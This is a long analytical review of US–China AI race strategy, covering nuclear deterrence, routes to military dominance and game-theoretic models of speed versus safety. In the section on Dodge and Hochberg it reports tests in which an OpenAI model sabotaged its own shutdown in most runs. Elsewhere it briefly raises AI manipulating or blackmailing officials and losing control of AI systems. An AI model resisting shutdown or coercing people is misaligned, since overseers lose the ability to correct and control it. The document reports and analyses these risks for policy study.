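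Even after a scientific advance, the attacker would have to build the sensors, spread them across the oceans, and destroy submarines, silos and mobile launchers almost at once. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not make such a strike reliable. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the attacker could lose several cities if even a small part of it failed.

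The defender also has many cheap countermeasures, most of which need no advanced AI. It can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks so that cyberattacks can't reach it. It can use decoys, or choose its moves at random so that no machine can predict them. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

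A state that only disconnected its command system could still lose its deterrent, because better sensors could find its submarines. Fearon also has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail people in the chain of command, though he thinks nuclear weapons would hardly be the main worry by then. Smuggled warheads would preserve deterrence but make the world much more dangerous.

His argument is still the strongest reason to doubt that a lead in AI would bring domination, but it applies less to weaker forms of power. A nuclear arsenal deters invasion and extortion over vital interests, but it may not protect a country's trade or its position in a border dispute. A state could therefore gain a great deal from AI without being able to dominate its rivals.

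### Faster command

AI could help commanders find targets and plan further ahead than the enemy. Pruet and colleagues explain how a small difference in how far each side can plan could have a large effect. Some moves, such as a change to supply lines, look good at first but turn out badly several steps later. If one side's systems can plan ten steps ahead and the other's only six, the first side can set a trap at the eighth step that the other will miss. A side gains this advantage suddenly, once its systems can plan as far ahead as the trap.

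A commander needs forces that can carry out the plan and an organisation that will use the system. Many of the people OpenAI interviewed thought adopting AI would matter more than the technology itself. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The 2026 war against Iran shows other limits. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with AI helping to find and select them, although Ferguson thinks press reports exaggerated AI's part. The strikes also used up munitions that will take many months to replace. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz mostly with threats, a few drone strikes and mines, and faster targeting gave the United States no good way to respond. Defenders of the decisive view can fairly reply that the systems used in Iran were far short of superintelligence,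 but a better planner would still be limited by the supply of missiles.

### Autonomous weapons in mass

Large numbers of autonomous drones could replace soldiers and overwhelm defences built for fewer, more expensive targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI advances are unlikely to bring quick military dominance. On this view, a military's strength depends mainly on how many important weapons it has. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so a country with the best AI models might still lack the factories to use them.

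This route may even favour China. According to *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), China controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 per cent of its rare earths, which go into chips, motors and sensors. China also generates more electricity and builds data centres faster. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would design automated factories. But someone would have to build the first ones with existing machines and materials, and rivals would see the construction.

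### Economic growth

In the long run, economic strength and general technology have often changed the balance of power more than any weapon. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that sailors used to work out their longitude. It was made for trade, but it also let European navies reach countries they couldn't reach before. Pruet and colleagues also cite a model by the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, provided that AGI needs no more than 2,500 times the computing power used to train the largest model so far.

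Economic growth from AI depends on how widely businesses use it, and that growth takes time to become military power. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by developing it first. Pruet and colleagues would therefore measure how much AI output a country can sustain and how long it would need to redirect its computers to national purposes in an emergency. They also warn that a government could spend too much on the wrong kind of AI and end up weaker than rivals that invested more wisely.

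A country that wants growth has good reason to invest in power stations, skills and adoption, but much less reason to skip safety tests to release a model a month earlier.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The other five routes could all be slow enough for rivals to respond. If AI systems improved their successors, and each generation did so faster than the last, the leader might move far ahead on every route before anyone could react. This process, often called an "intelligence explosion", is the best reason to expect a sudden and decisive lead.

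For the lead to grow, each improvement has to make the next one easier, and the leader has to keep the results to itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think both are uncertain. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than moving ahead, but gains from more efficient algorithms might not diminish in the same way. They also see theft as a problem, and put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, where level five can stop the most capable states. A thief would still need enough chips and skilled people to use a stolen model.

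The leader would also gain nothing if it lost control of the system, and very fast progress makes that more likely.

### A case for speed without a final victory

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue for speed without relying on an intelligence explosion. They describe AI as a general enabling capability whose strategic value comes from chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. Arms control works by counting weapons and setting limits. They think this makes no sense for AI, because the same model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would find nothing different to count. They say that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they then edited it.

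They also expect China to cheat on any treaty. In their view, American courts would enforce it at home, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms ignored it, as Germany evaded the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union evaded later agreements. They want the United States to deny its rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

This is a serious case for staying ahead, but it does not justify putting off safety until the race is over, because industrial competition has no end. Dodge and Hochberg also describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow it. They conclude that models have begun to resist control, but they never weigh that danger against the benefits of speed.

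The objection to arms control is stronger against limits on AI in general than against limits on the largest projects. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on all AI development would be unworkable, and suggest separate agreements for narrow military systems such as autonomous drones. But they think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres visible to satellites, and that inspectors could tell it apart from ordinary commercial work. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could train such a system across many small sites or with far less computing power.

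Dodge and Hochberg's own plan depends on governments being able to track chips, and the smuggling cases they cite are a problem for export controls as well as for treaties. Export controls do have one advantage over treaties, since they don't rely on Chinese officials to report honestly.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind the strongest argument for racing, which are that superintelligence would be decisive and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that, under these same assumptions, a race would be extremely dangerous even for the likely winner.

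A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack before the project was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. The leader could avoid this in three situations:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing either.
- The leader keeps the project secret, which is unlikely at that scale.
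- The rival thinks it can win, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Spying does not solve this problem, because a rival that can steal the leader's models keeps up, while a rival that cannot has more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war would face a higher risk of losing control of its AI system. A system that could defeat every army would be especially dangerous to lose control of, and the sudden progress that made it decisive would leave little time to develop safeguards. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

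The argument about war has a gap, since a government might race in the hope of finishing before its rival understands the stakes. Aschenbrenner expected China to start late and then compete in earnest, so he would still have reason to hurry even if China does not understand the stakes today. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over work that looks harmless. However, they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

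They make a related objection to Aschenbrenner, who assumes that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a war and then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. The more decisive the advantage from superintelligence, the less plausible it is that China would wait for the United States to build it.

The argument about control is stronger, but defenders of racing reply that more capable AI can help with safety research, so faster progress could bring better safeguards as well as greater danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. They add that much safety research is about finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping.

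### Sabotage and first strikes

A trailing state's incentive to attack depends on how AI's benefits arrive. In Pruet and colleagues' comparison, if the benefits come gradually, the trailing state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they come abruptly and decisively, it may expect more harm from waiting than from a war. A lead is therefore most dangerous to hold when the benefits are abrupt and decisive, which is also when it is most valuable.

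In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (who also chaired the American commission of 2021) and Alexandr Wang propose using this incentive to prevent a race. They argue that major powers should deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Since each state would expect its own project to fail, none would start one.

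Deterrence of this kind could gain time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would last. Sabotage cannot stop chips and algorithms from improving, so a developer might eventually not need a large data centre. Better security could also make covert attacks useless and leave missiles as the only threat. Both sides would have to know where the limit was and believe that the other would enforce it, even as the technology changed. A mistaken belief that a rival was training a forbidden system could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject the proposal, because an unrestrained race might carry an even higher risk of nuclear escalation.

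A trailing state might also target the supply of chips instead of a rival's AI project. Ferguson thinks China could demand customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist. If that gave China control over Taiwan's chip factories, it would gain what it most lacks and threaten the American advantage in computing power, without an invasion or a blockade. China's leaders could want this even if they didn't believe in superintelligence, because advanced chips are valuable anyway.

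In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps draws the opposite lesson from the danger of miscalculation. She argues that states are most likely to misjudge one another during a long period when nobody knows who has what, and that a faster and more open race could shorten that period. In the same volume, Miles Brundage replies that companies already cut corners under competition. Kreps's idea also depends on openness, but states that fear theft and sabotage have strong reasons to hide their work.

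### The case for restraint

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that the United States does not need to win. Their CSIS report calls for a foreign policy of restraint, with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. In their view, China's pursuit of leadership in AI is not an existential threat, because American nuclear weapons protect the country whoever has the better models. They think a gap between the two countries matters only if it becomes large enough to endanger American territory.

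They think the United States should try to lead in AI, and they favour lighter regulation, public investment and cheap energy so that American companies can grow. They do not ask anyone to slow AI down. They use "restraint" to mean fewer wars and less coercive trade policy. A supporter could accept all of this and still oppose a compulsory safety test that delayed a release.

The position does remove the emergency, because if a Chinese lead would not threaten the country's survival, the government has no security reason to risk a catastrophe to prevent that lead. But the position relies on nuclear deterrence holding, and includes little argument that deterrence would withstand the threats that OpenAI's paper describes. It therefore depends on Fearon's argument or a similar one.

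### Why the replies cannot simply be added together

Critics of racing disagree about whether AI would be decisive. Fearon and the restraint paper deny that it would be. Katzke and Futerman accept that it would be for the sake of argument, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat it as a real prospect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant it while setting out the dangers, then question it.

They differ in how they value the possible outcomes. In the table, higher numbers are better for the country concerned. The three middle columns follow Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument from the racing view to their doubts about a decisive advantage, before they turn to deterrence and cooperation. The numbers in these columns only rank the outcomes.

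| Outcome | Racing view | After counting the risks | After also doubting a decisive advantage | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racing view, AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off holding back. Katzke and Futerman describe it instead as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Under the numbers they use, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

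The case for racing depends on how much a state would benefit from racing while its rivals hold back. Defenders of racing rank this outcome highest because the winner would be dominant. Katzke and Futerman rank it far below shared restraint because the winner might face war, lose control of its AI, or become a dictatorship.

After questioning whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But in the payoffs they give at that stage, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race. Their case therefore depends on two claims not included in those payoffs: that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that cooperation, or perhaps deterrence, can make it less likely to. Both are plausible, since each government watches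 the other, but they are claims about how leaders in Beijing and Washington behave, which can't be settled with a payoff table.

The last of their three columns also combines reasons that partly exclude each other. If AI is decisive, the prize for winning is enormous, but a rival has a strong motive for preventive war. If AI is not decisive, the prize is smaller, and a well-informed rival has little reason to attack. A critic may argue that racing is a bad choice in both cases, but cannot combine the full danger of a decisive technology with the small prize of an indecisive one.

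Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. If both governments wrongly think AI will be decisive, they could fight a war over an advantage neither would have gained. The risk of losing control of AI is partly separate from the dispute over whether it will be decisive, because an AI system can do great harm without being able to defeat an army.

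## Mathematical models of speed and safety

A payoff table can rank outcomes, but it doesn't show how likely each one is or how bad a catastrophe would have to be before racing was no longer worthwhile. Race models quantify both. Each model specifies competitors who choose between speed and caution, how that choice affects who wins, a risk of catastrophe that rises with speed, and a value for every way the race can end. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

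### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system works safely equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

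A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

For two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
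| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Five teams at an enmity of 1 would face a risk of 80 to 83 per cent, depending on what they know. Unexpectedly, knowledge also raises the risk, because a team that cannot tell how it compares with the others has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is weak or sees a rival close behind.

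When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.3 therefore has a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1, and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. This is the careful version of the strategic priority argument, which holds that a lead gives a team room to take precautions and that a team with almost no lead can take almost none.

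At the highest level of enmity in the model, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. At any lower level, a disaster is worse, but never by more than the value of a safe win. The model therefore cannot represent the view that human extinction is worse than defeat by a larger margin.

### Two states that race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed that limit. They model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities describe their situation:

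- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win pays 1 and a safe loss pays 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The catastrophe cost, C, is what both states lose if the winner's system escapes control. A catastrophe pays −C, and C can be greater than 1.
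- Uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck affects the result.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is about 2.718. Level states each win half the time. With σ at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 gives the frontrunner an 88 per cent chance, and with σ at 0.2 the same gap gives it only 73 per cent.

In the model, a state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has a safety level of 0.85. The difference of 0.15 sets both the risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, which is 15 per cent, and the speed a state gains by racing alone, which shifts the capability gap by 0.15 in its favour. These two numbers need not be equal in the real world, because a slow precaution could remove less risk than a quick one.

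The figure of 15 per cent comes from expert opinion. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are around 5 per cent, while between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. They chose a number between the various estimates. But those researchers were judging the risk from advanced AI in general, and the figure in the model should be the extra risk that comes from racing.

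A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. As in the 2013 model, only the winner's safety counts. Comparing the payoffs for racing and pausing gives a threshold for C, below which racing pays. The threshold is different when the rival races, because a state that pauses then has a smaller chance of winning. For two level states, the formulas give:

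| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Racing pays against a state that pauses if C is below | Racing pays against a state that races if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the prize is smaller or luck plays a larger role, a less harmful catastrophe is enough to make pausing attractive. Skipping precautions does less to improve the odds of winning when the result depends more on luck.

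The thresholds divide the possible situations into four:

- **Both race.** Each state fears the rival's victory more than the catastrophe. This is most common when the states are nearly level.
- **A game of trust.** Each state will pause if the other does and race if the other does, so both pausing and both racing are stable.
- **Only the laggard races.** The frontrunner is likely enough to win that it would rather be careful, while the laggard sees its only chance in haste.
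- **Both pause.** The catastrophe cost is so high that racing no longer pays for either.

Defenders of speed fear the third situation most. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2. If both states pause, the laggard wins 12 per cent of the time. Racing alone raises its chance to 38 per cent, which is worth the risk if C is below about 3.6. The frontrunner prefers to pause even when the laggard races, if C is above about 1.35, because it still wins 62 per cent of the time and avoids adding a danger of its own. Both states race when C is below 1.35 and pause when it is above 3.6.

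Two features of the model favour restraint. Pausing removes all risk, which no known safety method can do, and one state still wins when both pause, because their chances of winning always add up to 1. "Pausing" in the formulas is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence. Because one state always wins, σ also cannot represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, although Roussel and colleagues describe it that way.

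They also argue that governments increasingly see the catastrophe cost as high, which would make a stable pause more likely. Most of their evidence, such as Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, predates Trump's return to office. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 fit their argument better, though these came from companies rather than governments.

### A worked example

A simpler example uses numbers chosen only for illustration. Two equal states each choose whether to race. Each wins half the time if they make the same choice, and a state that races alone wins 70 per cent of the time. Unlike in the model above, each state that races adds its own independent 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, whether or not it wins. If both race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which leaves a risk of 27.75 per cent.

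When W is 1, a safe loss has a payoff of 0, so the expected payoff is the chance of a safe win minus C times the chance of catastrophe. When W is 0.5, a safe loss has a payoff of 0.5.

| Outcome for one state | W = 1 | W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| It races alone | 0.85 × 0.7 − 0.15C = 0.595 − 0.15C | 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) − 0.15C = 0.7225 − 0.15C |
| It pauses while the rival races | 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15C = 0.255 − 0.15C | 0.85 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) − 0.15C = 0.5525 − 0.15C |
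| Both race | 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775C = 0.361 − 0.2775C | 0.7225 × 0.75 − 0.2775C = 0.542 − 0.2775C |

When W = 1 and the rival pauses, racing is the better choice if 0.595 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, so C must be below 0.095 / 0.15, or about 0.63. If the rival races, still with W = 1, racing is the better choice if 0.361 − 0.2775C is more than 0.255 − 0.15C, so C must be below 0.106 / 0.1275, or about 0.83.

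If C is below about 0.63, each state does best to race regardless of what the other does. Between about 0.63 and 0.83, each does best to copy its rival. Above 0.83, each does best to pause even if the other races.

When W is 0.5, pausing has a higher payoff than racing for any C of zero or more. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 0.75 and racing yields at most 0.7225. If the rival races, pausing yields 0.5525 and racing yields 0.542 when C is zero, and the difference grows as C rises.

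When W is 1, total defeat is worth 0. The threshold C of 0.83 then describes a government that sees a slightly smaller gap between catastrophe and defeat than between defeat and victory. Anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than life under a foreign power will set C much higher and, on these numbers, should not race.

A defender of speed can fairly dispute the 15 per cent figure. If each racer adds only 5 per cent to the risk of catastrophe, all else equal, the thresholds for C rise to 3.3 and 3.5. Racing would then be the best choice even for a government that considers the gap between defeat and catastrophe three times as large as the gap between victory and defeat. If each racer adds 30 per cent, racing against a rival that pauses would not be the better choice at any C of zero or more.

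The rule for who creates risk matters as much as the size of the risk. With the same 70 per cent chance and W = 1, Roussel and colleagues' rule puts the thresholds at about 0.90 and 2.78. At W = 0.5, their rule produces a game of trust for values of C up to about 0.89, where both states pause in the worked example. A state that joins a race raises the risk only from 10.5 to 15 per cent under their rule, because only one system will ever matter, whereas it raises the risk from 15 to 27.75 per cent in the worked example.

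### Prisoner's dilemma or game of trust

In the example with W equal to 1, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 0.63. Both race and get at most 0.361 each, although each would get 0.5 if both paused. A promise to pause would not hold, because each state would gain by breaking it. When C is between 0.63 and 0.83, a state that expects its rival to pause has no reason to break the promise, so the problem is assuring each state that the other will pause.

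Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when one game turns into the other. In their model, written for the research organisation RAND, two equal countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other gets AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which is already weighted by its probability.

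A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the improvement in its chance of coming first multiplied by the difference in value between coming first and second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared cost, c. If A is 1, B is 0 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2, so a shared cost above 0.2 turns the dilemma into a game of trust.

But if one country accelerates, the other does best to accelerate too, however large the loss from acceleration. One accelerating country is enough to bring the full loss on both, so the other adds nothing to it by joining in, and raises its own chance of coming first from 30 to 50 per cent. Once both are accelerating, the race is stable because neither gains by returning to the baseline alone.

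Abraham and colleagues also model a game of many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, the net gain from accelerating counts only a ninth as much as the difference in interim benefits between slower and faster development. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats. This threat is a weaker deterrent as AGI approaches, because a country that wins the race by cheating ends the game before the other can retaliate.

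*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument but treats the risk of doom as a separate variable. If its rival pauses, a state that builds superintelligence is sure to win the race, so it only has to weigh the value of winning against the danger of doom. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes one of trust, in which each state prefers to pause if the other does, once the risk passes 50 per cent. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. These thresholds don't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state can't lose by pausing when its rival has also paused.

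That last step is open to doubt because it depends on the rival keeping its word. If the rival might cheat, the fear of defeat returns and raises how much trust a state needs before it will pause. This is also why Katzke and Futerman, who reached the trust game by verbal argument, emphasize verification so heavily.

The same three zones appear in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, only unsafe play is stable up to a maximum risk of about 51 per cent. Both are stable from there to 92 per cent, and only safe play is stable above that. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

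### A race that has already started

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion. He considers two players on the point of deploying AGI. If the system is safe, which happens with probability π, it is worth V. The leader pays an investment cost I and keeps the prize, apart from a share S that goes to the follower. If it is unsafe, both suffer a loss D. Their payoffs are:

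- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player moves first as soon as leading is worth more than following. The loss term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. A player will therefore deploy once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad D is.

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8, D is 10 and the follower gets nothing. A player will deploy once the system is worth 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only above (1 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.8 = 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", in which each player deploys despite expecting a loss. If D doubles to 20, the upper limit rises to 6.25 while the lower limit stays at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

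Players who distrust each other's safety work deploy even sooner. If each thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's 75 per cent, the value at which each deploys falls from 1.25 to 0.625. A greater fear of catastrophe would lower that value further, because each player would be more anxious to keep the rival from deploying first.

Tan's algebra is right, but the result depends on what "waiting" means. In his comparison, a player that waits lets the rival deploy at the same moment with the same risk. But safety in his model improves with research time, so if waiting delayed deployment by even a few months, π would rise and the loss term would no longer cancel. Tan acknowledges that his model differs from the RAND model, in which countries choose before the race begins. His result applies to two players who are each certain that the other is about to act,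 and it is a strong argument for reaching an agreement before they reach that point.

Tan proposes remedies that change the payoffs. A developer could post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan admits is impossible when D is global ruin, although a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the developers could share the prize. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the follower 40 per cent would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together, and an equal split would remove the reason to go first.

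### Competitors who can slow down and speed up again

Real competitors make more than one decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while watching each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the capabilities of a firm that is racing. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap.

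When two firms are tied and at the limit of what is safe, keeping pace with safety is worth more to them than racing only if the risk from racing exceeds the growth they give up. Suppose racing raises each firm's profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety advances at 60 per cent of full speed. If the firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 6 per cent a year, so the slower pace is worthwhile only if the effective risk from racing is more than 4 per cent a year.

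Racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate risk, and pacing is the only equilibrium at high risk. A leader that paces stops development some distance ahead of safety and waits until safety or its rival catches up. Waiting makes sense because the leader's own system creates the danger. Faster safety research helps, but a race is still possible even if safety progresses almost as fast as development.

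Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Competitors who cared about the wider harm from a disaster would find restraint easier than the firms in their model, which lose only profits. But restraint is harder when a competitor can hide its progress, because it can build a large lead before the other responds. States that fear spies and sabotage have more reason to hide their progress than most firms do.

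### Three companies and the White House Accord

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster rival companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. In the model, three laboratories develop AI through a "takeoff period", which runs from a system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest is used to serve customers.

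When the laboratories race, they use half of their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for all three together, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6 per cent. The rule would nearly stop capability research, cutting it to 0.06 per cent of computing power. Progress would continue only because total computing power doubles every six months.

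Gan takes the 75 per cent risk of catastrophe and the 18 months as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and then adjusts how strongly the market rewards an early arrival until they choose to do so. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would help if a race carried a 75 per cent risk, but it cannot establish that the risk is that high. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. Below a starting risk of about 12 per cent, no reward for speed makes the assumed pace an equilibrium.

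The reason for haste is clearest in what each company demands for one more month of delay. Delay lowers the hazard, a measure of danger that adds up over time, because safety researchers learn more before the next advance. Under a common rule, the companies accept another month if it lowers the hazard by 0.25 per cent, their monthly discount rate. A racing company demands 8.3 per cent:

- It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so the discount rate weighs three times as much: 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 per cent.
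- It also loses ground to two rivals in the contest for the market, which adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 per cent. Here 0.075 is the reward for being a month ahead, and 0.5 is the prize's share of everything at stake for the companies.

The White House Accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. It changes none of the terms in this calculation, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Writing the same four layers of control into law would make them binding but would not slow the race either.

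Audits could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety. Gan tests this by raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent, but companies that feel safer also increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of computing power, the most that the safety share allows. The same safety effort under a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent.

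One company's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds them all. If one company cuts its research to the level set by a common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk is still 57 per cent. The companies would all slow to the level of the common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Gan notes that real releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read them too.

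The model is far from the rivalry between states, because its players are companies competing for customers and a government can impose a rule on all of them. Nobody can impose a rule on both the United States and China. A rule that added 51 months would also be useless to a country with a lead of one or two years. The case in Gan's model closest to that country's position is a common rule that may delay completion by at most 12 months. It cuts the risk from 75 to 47 per cent, which suggests that a government with even a modest lead could make development a good deal safer if it chose to use that lead to slow down.

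### What survives a change of model

In all of these models, a smaller difference between winning and losing either slows the race or leaves its speed unchanged. Depending on the model, a smaller difference means less enmity, a lower W, a smaller gap between A and B, a larger share for the follower or a smaller commercial prize. Agreements to share the benefits of AI could therefore help slow the race, but only if governments believe that the winner would honour them.

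The claim that racing is always the best choice for a self-interested state does not hold across the models. It holds when the catastrophe cost or the risk is low, or when the rival is already certain to deploy. Whether a high catastrophe cost can stop a race depends mainly on how much danger a state adds by joining a rival that races:

| Model | Risk added by joining a race | Result if catastrophe is bad enough |
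|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | None | Both pausing and both racing are stable |
| Tan | None | The race continues |
| Roussel and colleagues, with the worked example's 70% | 4.5 percentage points | Both pause |
| Worked example | 12.75 percentage points | Both pause |

It is uncertain which entry best describes the real world. If one uncontrolled system is enough for a catastrophe, two hasty projects are more dangerous than one. But the risks are independent only if the projects would fail for different reasons. American and Chinese developers who use similar methods might make the same mistakes, and a second project would then add less risk than the worked example assumes.

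The models differ on whether openness between competitors makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing the competitors' strength usually increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race early on but set off a sprint near the end. These results differ partly because of what competitors can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, they can adjust their safety only once, so they cut it when they learn that a rival is close. Firms that can respond to each other over time can also use the information to check that the other is holding back.

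More competitors usually mean more risk, but there are exceptions. In the 2013 model, extra teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than haste. In Gan's model, each laboratory may slow down as others join if every new laboratory adds its own risk, though the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

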